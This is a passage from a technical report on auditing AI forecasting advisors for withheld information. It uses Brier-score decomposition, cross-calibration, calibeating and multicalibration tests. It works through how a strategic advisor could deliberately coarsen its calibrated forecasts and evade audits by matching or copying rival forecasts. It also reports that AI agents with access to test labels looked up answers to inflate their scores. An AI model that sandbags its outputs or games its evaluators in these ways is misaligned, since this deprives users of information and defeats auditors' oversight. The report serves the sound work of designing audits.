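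From the score alone, then, the auditor learns only that the best possible score is between 0 and 0.1275. Outside knowledge can narrow the range. For example, people who know how a fair coin works don't expect any forecaster to beat 50% on it.

### Limits on computation

Information levels don't account for the computation needed to draw conclusions from the information. Suppose each case file contains the outcome, securely encrypted, along with everything needed to check a decryption. The file determines the outcome, so the best possible score given that information is zero, but nobody without the key can do better than forecasting the base rate. Dwork and colleagues make the general point with an example in which half of all cases are certain to have the event and the other half are certain not to. If no efficient method can tell the two halves apart, a forecast of 50% for every case is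 the best that is computationally feasible.

They propose a standard that takes this into account. A forecaster is outcome indistinguishable if a family of tests can't tell real outcomes from outcomes simulated with its forecasts. For every test $A$ in the family, the requirement is

$$\big|\Pr[A(x,y,p)=1] - \Pr[A(x,\tilde y,p)=1]\big| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $x$ describes the case, $y$ is the real outcome and $\tilde y$ is a simulated outcome that equals 1 with probability $p(x)$. When the tests see the forecasts for sampled cases, this is closely equivalent to calibration within each of many groups of cases.

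A forecast that is calibrated within every possible group must equal $q$, and so is fully informative, but a forecast can pass a limited family of tests without equalling $q$. Dwork and colleagues measure a computation by the size of the circuit that performs it. They prove that if every test has size at most $s$, some forecaster of size about $s/\varepsilon^2$ passes them all, however complicated the process behind the outcomes. They write that it is possible to learn "an *incorrect* model that cannot be detected by efficient inspection". An advisor with better forecasts could issue that model's forecasts instead and still pass all the auditor's tests (own inference). This goes further than the argument in section 4, because here the auditor can also look at the facts of each case.

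Dwork and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about which problems are computationally hard, forecasters need far more computation to pass tests in which the tester can query them on chosen cases. They take this as a reason to let auditors query a prediction system instead of seeing only its past predictions. Some forecasters can still pass, so querying gives auditors a stronger test but doesn't certify that a forecast is fully informative.

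Limited data can make a perfect forecast look miscalibrated. Dai and colleagues checked calibration across 53 groups in a world about peer review and 45 in one about credit risk. The exact probabilities showed some error at every sample size they tried, so an auditor who demanded zero error would reject them.

### Estimating the lowest achievable error

Machine-learning researchers have long tried to estimate how well any model could do on a task. Their usual target is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve from the given features:

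$$\text{Bayes error} = \mathbb{E}[\min(q,\,1-q)].$$

In the market example it is 5% for someone who knows yesterday's state.

The Bayes error is a poor target for an auditor even when it is known exactly. In section 4's example, the advisor's private probability was equally likely to be 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, which gives a Bayes error of 25%. An advisor that rounds every forecast to 25% or 75% also makes the wrong call 25% of the time, although the rounding loses 0.02 of resolution (own calculation). The auditor should instead estimate $\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]$, the best Brier score. The main methods can be adapted to estimate it, but each needs an assumption that the auditor will struggle to justify.

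Comparing similar cases gives an estimate of the best possible Brier score. If two cases both have probability $q$, their outcomes differ with probability $2q(1-q)$, so the estimate is half the share of near-identical pairs whose outcomes differ. Among market days that follow the same state, 9.5% of pairs differ, which gives 0.0475 (own calculation). The idea goes back to a 1967 result by Cover and Hart. *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (2026) restates their result that, with unlimited data, a classifier that copies the outcome of the most similar case makes at most twice as many errors as the best classifier.

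The method assumes that similar cases have nearly the same probability, and that there are enough cases to find close matches. For an audit, the recorded features must also include whatever the advisor knew. If the auditor didn't record yesterday's state, half of all pairs have different outcomes, and the estimate is 0.25.

Dai and colleagues could test this kind of method because they knew the true Bayes error. With 4,000 cases, the estimated range often lay entirely above it, especially when the memos hid the least information. Adding cases closed the gap only slowly. This error favours a withholder because it makes a vague forecast look close to the best possible. Dai and colleagues didn't try the method on the world with the secret tag, where identifiers almost never repeat and a standard encoding of them carries no signal. An auditor who looked only for similar identifiers would conclude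 that they carry no information, even though someone who knows the tag and the rule could almost settle the question from a single letter.

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026) write in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* that other methods using cases and their outcomes often assume that the density of cases stays within limits or varies smoothly.

*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) estimates the Bayes error without using the features. It averages $\min(c,1-c)$ over a set of cases, where $c$ is the true probability for each case. With 1,000 cases, the estimate is within about 0.022 of the Bayes error with 95% confidence (own calculation from the paper's bound). An auditor who had the true probabilities wouldn't need the method. Random noise in the supplied probabilities biases the estimate, unless someone also says which side of 50% each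 true probability is on.

Ishida and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities by asking many people to label each case, which can work for photographs. But a forecast event has only one outcome, and therefore one label, so $\min(y,1-y)$ is always zero and every event would appear perfectly predictable.

To estimate the Bayes error, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, start from probabilities that may be wrong and correct them with isotonic regression, the method behind CORP in section 2. They prove that this works if the original probabilities rank the cases correctly. Calibration alone doesn't ensure a correct estimate. For example, if the features fully determine the outcome and both outcomes are equally common, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated but gives an estimated Bayes error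 of 50%, when the true value is zero.

An advisor that withholds information can break the ranking assumption. The market advisor reports 15% on some 95% days and 85% on some 5% days. An auditor who used those forecasts in this method would estimate the Bayes error at 15%, when it is actually 5% (own calculation). Because 15% is also the advisor's rate of wrong calls, the auditor would conclude that the advisor had no room to improve.

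These estimates have misled people on real data. Ishida and colleagues suggested that an image classifier called the Vision Transformer had reached, or nearly reached, the Bayes error on standard benchmarks. On one of them, a set of small photographs sorted into animals and other things, Ushio and colleagues report that the estimated Bayes error is higher than the classifier's actual error of 0.05%. They explain that the estimate used labels from people who saw only the shrunken photographs, while the classifier was scored against labels from a process that began with the full-size ones. The estimate therefore measured how unsure people were when they had less information than went into the benchmark's labels.

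Researchers can check an estimator of the Bayes error on real data by flipping some outcomes at random and seeing whether the estimate rises as it should. Flipping a share $r$ of outcomes changes a Bayes error of $R$ to $R(1-2r)+r$. This check catches estimators that respond badly to noise. It wouldn't catch the mistake in the market example, since an estimate that starts at 15% can rise exactly as it would if 15% were the true value (own reasoning).

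**Making no assumptions.** In *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, Barber (2020) studied confidence intervals for the probability of an outcome in an individual case that are valid whatever process generated the data. When no exact set of features has a positive chance of recurring, these intervals have a minimum length that more data can't reduce. This is because, as in the two worlds above, data in which no case recurs can't distinguish a 30% chance from a pattern of fixed outcomes too fine to detect.

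### What a better forecaster proves

A calibrated rival with a lower refinement loss proves that better forecasts were possible with the rival's information. If a rival scores 0.09 on the market advisor's days, 0.1275 wasn't the best possible score. Each better rival lowers the auditor's upper bound on the best possible score. A failed search for a better rival leaves the bound unchanged, and no number of failed searches shows that the bound equals the best possible score.

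A rival forecast that scores better proves that a forecast is not fully informative only if the rival hasn't seen the answers. Dai and colleagues gave AI agents access to the labelled test cases, and some of the agents scored 100%, above the best accuracy that the visible information allowed. Many of the agents' programs looked up the answers or memorised corrections. When Dai and colleagues scored the same predictions against the exact probabilities, average accuracy fell below the best achievable. An auditor of real events doesn't know the exact probabilities, so can't do this second scoring and has to control what the rival sees.

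A long failed search can still be decent evidence that the limit is near, depending on how good the searchers are. Dai and colleagues compared a simple statistical model with an agent that writes prediction programs. In the peer-review and credit-risk worlds, these fell furthest short of the best accuracy when the memos revealed the most. If several rivals reach the same mediocre score, they may all have missed the same pattern or all lack the same evidence.

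### Three ceilings

"The best possible forecast" can refer to three different ceilings on how informative a forecast could be:

- what the world allows, given every fact that exists before the event
- what the available data allow, with unlimited computation
- what this advisor could have worked out from the data it had.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado separate the first two by adding a term for facts about the world that the data don't reveal. Their split doesn't include the advisor's own limits, but the same algebra can include them too (own extension). The Brier score of a calibrated forecast is then the sum of four terms, which measure what the advisor withheld, what it couldn't work out, what the data don't show, and real chance. The four advisors in the table all announce 15% or 85% and score 0.1275 (own calculations).

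| Source of the loss | Withholder, outcomes fixed | Weak advisor, outcomes fixed | Withholder, real chance | Honest advisor, real chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 0.0800 | 0 | 0.0800 | 0 |
| Beyond the advisor's ability | 0.0376 | 0.1176 | 0 | 0 |
| Not in the data | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0 | 0 |
| Real chance | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.1275 |
| Brier score | 0.1275 | 0.1275 | 0.1275 | 0.1275 |

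In the first two columns, someone with unlimited computation could use the data to make forecasts of 1% or 99%. The first advisor could reach only 5% or 95%, and the second only 15% or 85%.

To tell whether an advisor is withholding information, an auditor must compare its score with the advisor's own ceiling, the best score possible with what the advisor knows. An auditor who instead compares the weak advisor with the best use of the data finds a gap of 0.1176 and may accuse it of hiding something it never knew. If the advisor has evidence that the auditor lacks, the auditor's estimate of the ceiling is too low, and an advisor that reaches it can look fully informative while withholding a great deal.

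Models given the same evidence differ in how they use it. Dai and colleagues used the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence from section 2 to measure how far reported probabilities were from the exact ones. In the peer-review world, 50 worked examples reduced the average divergence of Jev, a model built to output decision probabilities, from 0.248 to 0.203. The same number of examples raised the average divergence of GPT-5.6 Luna, a general language model, from 0.199 to 0.411. Some of this divergence may be calibration error, which relabelling could remove. But Luna's probabilities moved further from the exact ones when it had more evidence, even though nobody had given it a reason to hide anything.

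The quality of an advisor's data therefore doesn't show an auditor how well the advisor could forecast, and neither does another model's performance on the same data. The auditor needs evidence about the advisor itself, and the clearest evidence comes from experiments that control what the advisor knows.

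## Testing the advisor's forecasts against rival forecasters and reference models

Auditors can rarely control what an advisor knows, but they can often get other forecasts of the same events. These may come from a rival, such as another company's AI system or a panel of human forecasters, or from a reference model that the auditor builds.

### Average scores and skill scores

The simplest comparison is between average scores. Forecasters often report it as a skill score, which is the share of the reference's loss that the advisor avoids:

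$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{advisor's average score}}{\text{reference's average score}}.$$

The coarse market advisor has a Brier skill of 49% relative to always forecasting the base rate, and the truthful advisor has 81%. If the auditor instead uses a reference model that forecasts 5% after a Low day and 95% after a High day, which has a Brier score of 0.0475, the coarse advisor's skill falls to −168% (own calculations). A positive skill score therefore shows only that the advisor beat the reference the auditor chose.

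Scores and skill scores are both misleading when forecasters answer different questions. Suppose the true probability is 5% or 95% on easy questions and 40% or 60% on hard ones. The base rate is 50% for both kinds. An advisor always announces the true probability. A rival announces 15% or 85% on easy questions, after mixing them as the market advisor does, and 50% on every hard one. The table shows what happens if the advisor answers mostly hard questions and the rival mostly easy ones (own calculations).

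| | Brier score, easy questions | Brier score, hard questions | Share of easy questions | Average score | Skill against the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 0.0475 | 0.2400 | 20% | 0.2015 | 19% |
| Rival | 0.1275 | 0.2500 | 80% | 0.1520 | 39% |

The advisor does better on both kinds of question but has a worse average and skill score. The skill score adjusts for the base rate, which is the same here, but not for how predictable the questions are. An advisor that can choose its questions can therefore appear more skilled by choosing predictable ones.

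Pooling questions with different base rates causes another error. If half the questions have a base rate of 10% and half have a base rate of 90%, someone who forecasts each question's base rate scores 0.09. Always forecasting the pooled base rate of 50% scores 0.25, so this person has a skill of 64% without knowing anything else about individual cases (own calculation).

The auditor should compare forecasts made on the same questions at the same time, since a forecaster who answers a day later can use an extra day of news.

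### Pairing the forecasts

When both forecasters answer the same questions, the auditor can subtract one score from the other on each question and average the differences. This cancels much of the luck in the outcomes. For example, if both forecasters announce 5% and the event happens, they take the same large loss and the difference is zero.

Suppose the market advisor is truthful except on a random 1% of days, when it announces 50%. On those days its expected Brier score is 0.25 instead of 0.0475, so its average score rises by $0.01 \times 0.2025 = 0.002025$. To detect an average loss of $\delta$ at the two-sided 5% level with 50% power, meaning an even chance of noticing it, the auditor needs about

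$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

cases, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of whatever the auditor averages. An auditor who somehow knew that the best average score was 0.0475 would average the advisor's scores, which have a variance of about 0.0385. An auditor with a fully informed rival would average the differences, which are zero on 99% of days and have a variance of only 0.00079. The table gives the number of cases for this policy and three others (own calculations).

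| What the advisor does | Average loss | Cases needed against a known best score | Cases needed when paired with a fully informed rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces 15% or 85% after mixing the days | 0.08 | 38 | 33 |
| Announces 50% on 10% of days | 0.02025 | 360 | 71 |
| Announces 50% on 1% of days | 0.002025 | 36,000 | 740 |
| Announces 50% on 0.1% of days | 0.0002025 | 3,600,000 | 7,400 |

Pairing helps a great deal when the advisor rarely withholds information, but hardly at all when it withholds every day, because its forecasts then differ from the rival's every day. If the advisor withholds a tenth as often, the auditor needs about ten times as many cases with pairing and about a hundred times as many without it.

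These figures are optimistic. An 80% chance of detection requires roughly twice as many cases, or 74,000 and 1,500 for the advisor that announces 50% on 1% of days. The formula is also rough for the paired test, because the two forecasters differ on only about seven of the 740 cases. It also assumes that cases are independent, and a thousand forecasts about companies in the same recession provide much less evidence than a thousand unrelated ones.

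### Whether another forecast adds anything

Comparing average scores, paired or not, reveals a problem only if the rival is better overall, but a rival that is worse overall can still expose withholding through other tests.

Suppose the advisor again announces 50% on a random 1% of days and is truthful otherwise. The rival has a feed that gets yesterday's state wrong at random one day in nine, so it announces 15% or 85%. The advisor's score is about 0.05, much better than the rival's 0.1275. But on the days when the advisor announces 50%, the state the rival rates more likely occurs 85% of the time. The auditor would need about 900 days to collect nine such days, and would then have about a 60% chance of rejecting the advisor's 50% at the 5% level (own calculation).

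The general test is to sort the cases by the advisor's forecast, sort each group again by the rival's, and check whether the advisor's number still matches the frequency. If it does, the advisor is cross-calibrated with respect to the rival. For a binary event, the definition used by Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, becomes

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid p, r) = p,$$

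where $p$ is the advisor's forecast and $r$ the rival's. The second forecast can be any known fact about the case, such as yesterday's state. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, connect the idea to a 2008 paper by Feinberg and Stewart, which they cite for the name, and to an older test in economics called forecast encompassing.

The coarse market advisor fails badly against a reference model that uses only yesterday's state. On days when the advisor forecasts a 15% chance of a High market, the market turns out High 5% of the time after a Low day and 95% of the time after a High day. The ordinary calibration test misses this because the market is High on exactly 15% of these days overall.

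The auditor can also measure how much the second forecast adds. A result of Foster and Hart's, written here for the Brier score, is

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(p - f_{p,r})^2\big]}_{\text{joint calibration error}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(p - f_p)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\text{resolution of } (p,r) - \text{resolution of } p}_{\text{what the rival adds}},$$

where $f_p$ is the event's frequency when the advisor announces $p$, and $f_{p,r}$ is its frequency when the rival also announces $r$. It follows from splitting the advisor's score twice, once with the cases grouped by $p$ and once with them grouped by $p$ and $r$. For a calibrated advisor the middle term is zero, so the joint calibration error is exactly the resolution that the rival adds. In the running example it is 0.08, all of the withheld information.

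Running the test in the other direction is also useful. Once the auditor knows yesterday's state, the coarse advisor's forecast adds nothing, because the chance of High is 5% or 95% whatever the advisor announced. An auditor who found this would know that the advisor's forecasts told users less than a public fact did. (An advisor that knew about the reference model could match it and withhold everything else.)

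Foster and Hart express the same quantity as the decision value a rival adds, which is the increase in a user's best achievable average payoff from seeing both forecasts instead of the advisor's alone. At the umbrella costs, seeing yesterday's state as well as the coarse forecast cuts the user's average loss from 0.050 to 0.025 (own calculation). Foster and Hart prove that a forecaster is cross-calibrated with respect to a rival if and only if it is calibrated and the rival adds no decision value for any user with bounded payoffs.

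### When the test finds too little or too much

An advisor can pass the test against a rival even when their combined evidence would support a better forecast. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two fair coins. Alice sees one coin, Bob sees the other, and the event happens if the coins differ. Each can only forecast 50%, so they agree, and each is cross-calibrated with respect to the other. Yet anyone who saw both coins would know the outcome. To detect this, the auditor would have to sort the cases by both coins, because the event happens half the time whichever way either coin lands.

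An advisor that withholds nothing can also fail the cross-calibration test. The second forecaster in Section 3 uses separate evidence to announce 15% or 85%, and its errors are independent of the truthful advisor's given the outcome. Combining the two forecasts lowers the Brier score from 0.0475 to 0.0402 (own calculation), so the truthful advisor fails if the test is large enough.

Small samples produce a third kind of error, because sorting cases into more groups creates chance differences between them. If a calibrated advisor uses ten values, from 5% to 95%, and a rival picks one of ten numbers at random, the rival will seem to add about 0.015 to resolution over 1,000 cases (own calculation).

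### Calibeating

In *Calibeating* (2022), Foster and Hart describe a method that largely avoids this problem because it uses only past outcomes. The auditor replaces each number the advisor announces with the event's frequency on the earlier days when the advisor announced that number. If it rained on 40% of the earlier days when the advisor forecast 70%, the auditor forecasts 40%.

They call this calibeating, because in the long run it beats the advisor's Brier score by at least the advisor's calibration error. For a binary event, the auditor's score after $t$ days exceeds the advisor's refinement loss by at most

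$$|B|\,\frac{\ln t + 1}{t},$$

where $|B|$ is the number of different values the advisor uses. The guarantee holds for every sequence of outcomes and forecasts, even if an adversary picks both. With two values and 1,000 days, the limit is about 0.016. A slightly different rule, which mixes in 50% with a weight of $1/n$ on the $n$th use of each value, cuts it to 0.004 (own calculations from their bounds).

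Recalibration soon moves the forecasts of the advisor that writes 15% for every 5% day and 85% for every 95% day to about 5% and 95%, and the score approaches 0.0475. For the advisor that mixes the days, the recalibrated forecasts settle at the 15% and 85% it already announces. The score stays at about 0.1275 because recalibration can't restore information that the forecasts never contained.

To restore the missing information, the auditor needs another source. Foster and Hart extend the method to several forecasters by using how often the event occurred on past days when the forecasters gave the same combination of forecasts. An auditor who combines the coarse forecast with yesterday's state would soon score close to 0.0475. The difference between this score and the score from recalibrating the advisor alone estimates how much the second source adds. Because each forecast uses only earlier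 outcomes, chance patterns in those outcomes raise the combined forecast's score, so a useless rival will usually appear to make the forecasts slightly worse (own reasoning).

The number of combinations grows quickly as rivals are added. With an advisor and one rival that each use ten values, there are 100 combinations, and after 100,000 cases the first bound is 0.0125. With three such rivals, there are 10,000 combinations and the bound is 1.25, which is too large to guarantee anything (own calculations). Foster and Hart give more complicated methods with smaller errors for this situation.

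### Extending the result to other scores

Foster and Hart's 2026 paper asks whether these guarantees survive a change of score. For calibration they do. Under any bounded proper score, calibration error is at most a constant times the square root of the Brier calibration error, so a forecaster whose Brier calibration error vanishes is calibrated under all of them. (The logarithmic score isn't bounded. Their 2022 paper gives a separate version of calibeating for it.)

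Having a lower refinement loss than a rival doesn't carry over in the same way. The source gives a ten-day example with two forecasters, here called X and Y.

| Number of days | X announces | Y announces | Does the event happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% | yes |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | no |
| 3 | 20% | 50% | no |
| 3 | 80% | 50% | yes |
| 1 | 80% | 100% | yes |
| 1 | 80% | 0% | no |

X and Y are both perfectly calibrated. Y has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16, but X is very slightly better under the spherical score, which is also bounded and proper. An auditor who used only the Brier score would conclude that Y had all of X's information.

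The two forecasts together determine every outcome. When Y announces 50%, the event always happens if X announces 80% and never happens if X announces 20%. A forecaster who saw both could therefore score zero (own calculation). The auditor can detect this with cross-calibration, because Y's 50% forecasts are badly miscalibrated once they are sorted by X's forecasts.

Foster and Hart prove that if a forecaster is cross-calibrated with respect to a rival, its loss is at most the rival's refinement loss under every bounded proper score. An auditor who has established cross-calibration therefore doesn't need to repeat the comparison with other bounded proper scores.

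The rule of forecasting past frequencies has a weaker guarantee. It works for proper scores that change smoothly with the forecast, but can fail for a user who acts at a sharp threshold. Suppose the market alternates between Low and High, starting with Low, the advisor always makes the same announcement, and the rule's first forecast for High is 50%. The forecast is then 50% before each Low day and below 50% before each High day. A user who backs High when the forecast is at least 50%, and Low otherwise, is wrong every day, although always backing High would have been right half the time. The rule is therefore safer for measuring information than for replacing the advisor's forecasts.

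### Testing against the facts of each case

Often the auditor has no rival forecaster but does have a file on each case. The auditor can then test whether the facts in the file could improve the advisor's forecast. Researchers have developed several such tests, which detect somewhat different things.

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, estimate the grouping loss, which section 5 defined as the loss from giving the same number to cases that the information could have distinguished. They take the cases with similar forecasts, split them into regions by their features, and measure how much the event's frequency varies between regions, with a correction for chance variation. Among the market days marked 15%, eight-ninths follow a Low day and one-ninth follow a High day, so splitting them by yesterday's state gives a variance of

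$$\frac{8}{9}\times\frac{1}{9}\times(0.95-0.05)^2 = 0.08.$$

Splitting the cases by day of the week would give an estimate of roughly zero. Apart from sampling error, the estimate is therefore a lower limit on the grouping loss. A large value shows that the forecast leaves out something in the file, but a small value may only mean that the auditor chose the wrong split. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss in modern image and text classifiers, particularly on data unlike their training data.

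*Multicalibration* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of a large collection of overlapping groups, such as young borrowers, self-employed borrowers, and young self-employed borrowers. A multicalibration test checks every sizeable group for miscalibrated forecasts, whereas grouping loss is an average over all cases. This makes multicalibration the better test for an advisor that gives vague forecasts on one subject, provided the auditor's groups include that subject.

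Failures are easy to repair. If the forecast is 30% for a set of cases in one group and the event happens in 40% of them, the auditor changes the forecast to 40% for that set. If the set contains 5% of all cases, the average Brier score falls by $0.05 \times 0.10^2 = 0.0005$. The score can't fall below zero, so the repairs must end if each corrects at least a minimum error in a set of at least a minimum size.

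An auditor who tests 100 groups at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms even if the advisor is perfectly calibrated. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, the auditor would need to test each group at the 0.05% level. At 50% power, that takes about three times as many cases per group as testing at the 5% level (own calculation).

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test of whether an expert uses information beyond the recorded features of each case. The test pairs cases whose recorded features are identical or nearly so, then repeatedly swaps the expert's two forecasts in randomly chosen pairs and recomputes the average loss. If the expert used only the recorded features, the swaps make no systematic difference. If the real forecasts have a lower average loss than almost all the swapped versions, the expert had other information.

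For example, suppose that in each of five pairs of cases, the event happened in only one case, and the expert gave that case the higher forecast. Randomly swapping the forecasts within each pair would have a 1 in 32 chance of leaving the higher forecast on the correct case in all five (own calculation).

Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The doctors' decisions appeared to contain information that a standard screening tool lacked, even though the tool was arguably more accurate overall.

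An auditor can use the test in two ways (own reasoning). The first is to check whether the advisor's forecasts contain information missing from the auditor's file. The coarse market advisor would show no such expertise if the file contained yesterday's state, because that advisor mixes the days at random. The second is to check whether a rival knows something missing from the advisor's forecasts. For this, the auditor pairs cases with the same advisor forecast and swaps the rival's forecasts instead.

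Collina and colleagues use a more demanding condition, designed for two parties that exchange forecasts without showing each other their data. They group the cases by one party's current forecast and the other party's previous forecast. Within each group, no model from a chosen class should be able to beat the first party's forecast using that party's own data. An auditor with access to the advisor's inputs could apply the same condition to its forecasts. If a simple model using only those inputs beat the advisor on the days given a 15% forecast, that would show that the advisor's data supported a better forecast.

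### Forecasters who disagree

In Section 1, two calibrated forecasters put the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and 30% without contradicting each other. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) shows how to make such a disagreement testable.

The auditor collects all the days on which the first forecaster announces 60% and the second 30%. These forecasts are 30 percentage points apart, so at least one must differ from the actual frequency of rain on those days by 15 points or more. The auditor can tell which from the outcomes, corrects that forecaster's number for the set, and looks for another large set on which the two disagree. Each correction lowers the corrected forecaster's squared error, so the process ends with two sets of forecasts that nearly agree on nearly all cases and are both at least as accurate as the originals.

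In the market example, the auditor would start with the days when the advisor announces 15% and the reference model gives 95%. These make up one day in eighteen, and High happens on 95% of them, so the auditor would correct the advisor's forecast.

The procedure finds errors only where the forecasters disagree, so it finds none if two advisors both announce 50% every day. It could also find none when comparing two models from one developer that round their forecasts in the same way.

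Outcomes sometimes arrive too late to help, as with forecasts about the next decade. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares a model with a reference known to be calibrated, without using outcomes. In the paper's example, the reference always gives an investment a 50% chance of doubling in value, while the model gives 10% in half the cases and 70% in the rest, an average of 40%. They can't both be calibrated, so the model must be miscalibrated. The method makes the smallest change to the model's forecasts that removes the contradiction, which under the Brier score means moving them to 20% and 80% (own calculation).

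This comparison can't expose a calibrated advisor that withholds information. The coarse advisor's 15% and 85% average to 50%, and are also compatible with a rival's 5% and 95%, since the advisor's forecasts are a coarser version of the rival's. But if an auditor already knows that both forecasters are calibrated, the rival's larger variance would show that better forecasts are possible even before the outcomes arrive, because the variance of calibrated forecasts equals their resolution (section 3).

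### Cross-calibration between cooperating AI models

Shi and colleagues used cross-calibration to help AI models combine what they know. In their main task, two agents must find a path through a six-by-six maze, and each sees only half the cells. They take turns announcing a probability for each possible next move. Each agent's probabilities should stay calibrated when the cases are grouped by the other agent's previous announcement.

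A simplified model in the paper shows why coarse messages are harmful here. Two agents hold different pieces of evidence, three in all, that bear on a yes-or-no decision. If they exchange exact probabilities, they reach the best possible forecast after three rounds. If they exchange only recommendations, the first agent's recommendation is too coarse for the second agent's evidence to change it, so both keep repeating it. That recommendation differs from the best decision in a quarter of cases.

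Shi and colleagues also study agents that distort their forecasts. For a binary event, they write the distorted report as

$$\hat p = \tfrac12 + c\,(p - \tfrac12) + \lambda\,(p' - \tfrac12),$$

where $p$ is the agent's real probability and $p'$ is the previous announcement. The number $c$ makes the agent over- or underconfident, and a positive $\lambda$ pulls its report toward what the other agent has just announced. They prove that in their model, someone who sees both $\hat p$ and $p'$ can recover $p$ exactly, because for a given $p'$ every value of $p$ produces a different report. The same holds for any distortion with that property. The market advisor's mixing doesn't have it, since both a 5% day and a 95% day can produce a report of 15%.

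Shi and colleagues tested four OpenAI language models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini) on 30 mazes, with ten attempts at each. Asking for probabilities worked only slightly better than asking for a recommended move with GPT-4.1-mini, and about as well or worse with the other three. They then trained a small correction on 100 other mazes, using each forecast and the one before it. After four rounds, the corrected forecasts led to at least twice the success rate of the uncorrected ones for every model, and calibration error fell.

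Part of this gain had little to do with subtle uncertainty, because the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced any forecast favouring up or left with an even split between down and right did about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better than the crude rule. Shi and colleagues also point out that correcting the forecasts can't help if they contain little information.

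The results show that forecasts from current language models can fail a cross-calibration test through ordinary error, which an auditor has to rule out before suspecting deliberate withholding. They don't show how well the method would detect such withholding, because the agents had no reason to hide anything.

### From missing information to withheld information

When a rival's forecast or a known fact improves the advisor's forecast, the auditor learns that the advisor's forecast lacked some information. To conclude that the advisor withheld that information, the auditor also needs evidence that the advisor had it. The truthful advisor that failed against a forecaster with separate evidence was not withholding anything, and neither was the honest advisor whose feed was wrong one day in nine.

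Logs of the advisor's inputs can distinguish the faulty feed from deliberate mixing, which forecasts and outcomes alone could not. On one day in nine, the coarse advisor's forecast points to the wrong state. If the log for such a day shows the wrong state, the error came from the feed. If it shows the correct state, the advisor received the information but its forecast didn't reflect it. The auditor needs to check only a few of these days, but the logs must come from a system that the advisor can't alter.

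A log records what the advisor received, which may be more than it understood. The difference hardly matters in the market example, because anyone who can read yesterday's state can learn to forecast 5% or 95%. But if the log contains thousands of pages of case files, and a rival found the decisive fact in one of them, the auditor still needs evidence that the advisor could have found it too.

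## What comparison achieves when the advisor expects it

The comparisons in section 6 work well against an advisor that doesn't take them into account. But an advisor that expects the auditor to compare it with rivals can consider those rivals when choosing how much to withhold.

### Matching a rival

Suppose the best rival in the market example is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.10, while the advisor could reach 0.0475. If the auditor compares only average scores, the advisor needs no better than 0.10. A calibrated advisor that announces $a$ on half the days and $1-a$ on the other half scores $a(1-a)$, so it solves

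$$a(1-a) = 0.10, \qquad a \approx 0.113,$$

and announces 11.3% or 88.7%. To stay calibrated, it treats a random 7% of days as the opposite kind. It withholds $0.10 - 0.0475 = 0.0525$ of resolution. If a rival with a score of 0.08 turns up, the advisor moves to 8.8% and 91.2% and withholds 0.0325 (own calculations).

Matching the score isn't enough to pass the cross-calibration test. Suppose the rival also announces 11.3% or 88.7%, because its feed gets yesterday's state wrong on a random 7% of days, unrelated to the days the advisor switches. The two then disagree on about 13 days in every 100, and High occurs on half of those. The state the advisor favours would therefore fail to occur on six or seven of the 13 days, but the advisor's forecasts imply only one or two failures. Using both forecasts gives a Brier score of 0.078, so the rival adds 0.022 of resolution (own calculations).

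The advisor passes only if its forecast contains all the information in the rival's. An advisor that can predict the rival's forecast, or see it in advance, can copy it. High happens on 11.3% of the days when both announce 11.3%, so the copy passes. The advisor still scores 0.10 and withholds 0.0525.

The same strategy works against any number of rivals whose evidence the advisor also has. To pass, the advisor only has to announce the best forecast from that shared evidence, and it can withhold anything else it knows. Suppose it privately knows that half of the 5% days have a 0% chance of High and the other half a 10% chance, while half of the 95% days have a 90% chance and the other half a 100% chance. Against rivals who know only yesterday's state, it can announce 5% or 95%, pass every comparison, and withhold 0.0025 of resolution (own calculation).

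The auditor can do somewhat better by keeping the rivals' forecasts sealed until the advisor has announced its own. The advisor then can't tell when the rival's feed is wrong. If it mixes any days at random, its forecast leaves some doubt about yesterday's state, which the rival's imperfect reading of that state reduces. With enough days, the advisor fails the comparison unless it announces the full 5% and 95%. Even a rival whose feed is wrong one day in nine would add 0.015 of resolution to the forecasts of an advisor that mixes 7% of days (own calculations). A rival with imperfect information about a fact can therefore make the advisor reveal it exactly, but sealing doesn't help with facts that no rival has any information about, such as which of the 5% days are really 0% days.

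### What a second expert makes possible

Economists have studied a related problem, in which a tester wants to tell an expert who knows the true probabilities from one who doesn't. Foster and Vohra showed that when there is only one expert, an ignorant one can pass a calibration test. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) reports that Olszewski, Sandroni and Shmaya extended this result to every day-by-day test that a truthful expert is sure to pass.

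Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, trace the difficulty of testing a single expert to the fact that several layers of chance can look the same as one. Suppose each day's chance of High is set at random to 5% or 95%, with equal probability. To someone who can't see which, the outcomes look exactly like tosses of a fair coin. A test that fails a constant forecast of 50% here would therefore also fail a truthful expert forecasting a real fair coin. But if a second expert can see each day's chance and forecasts the same days, the constant 50% forecast does poorly by comparison.

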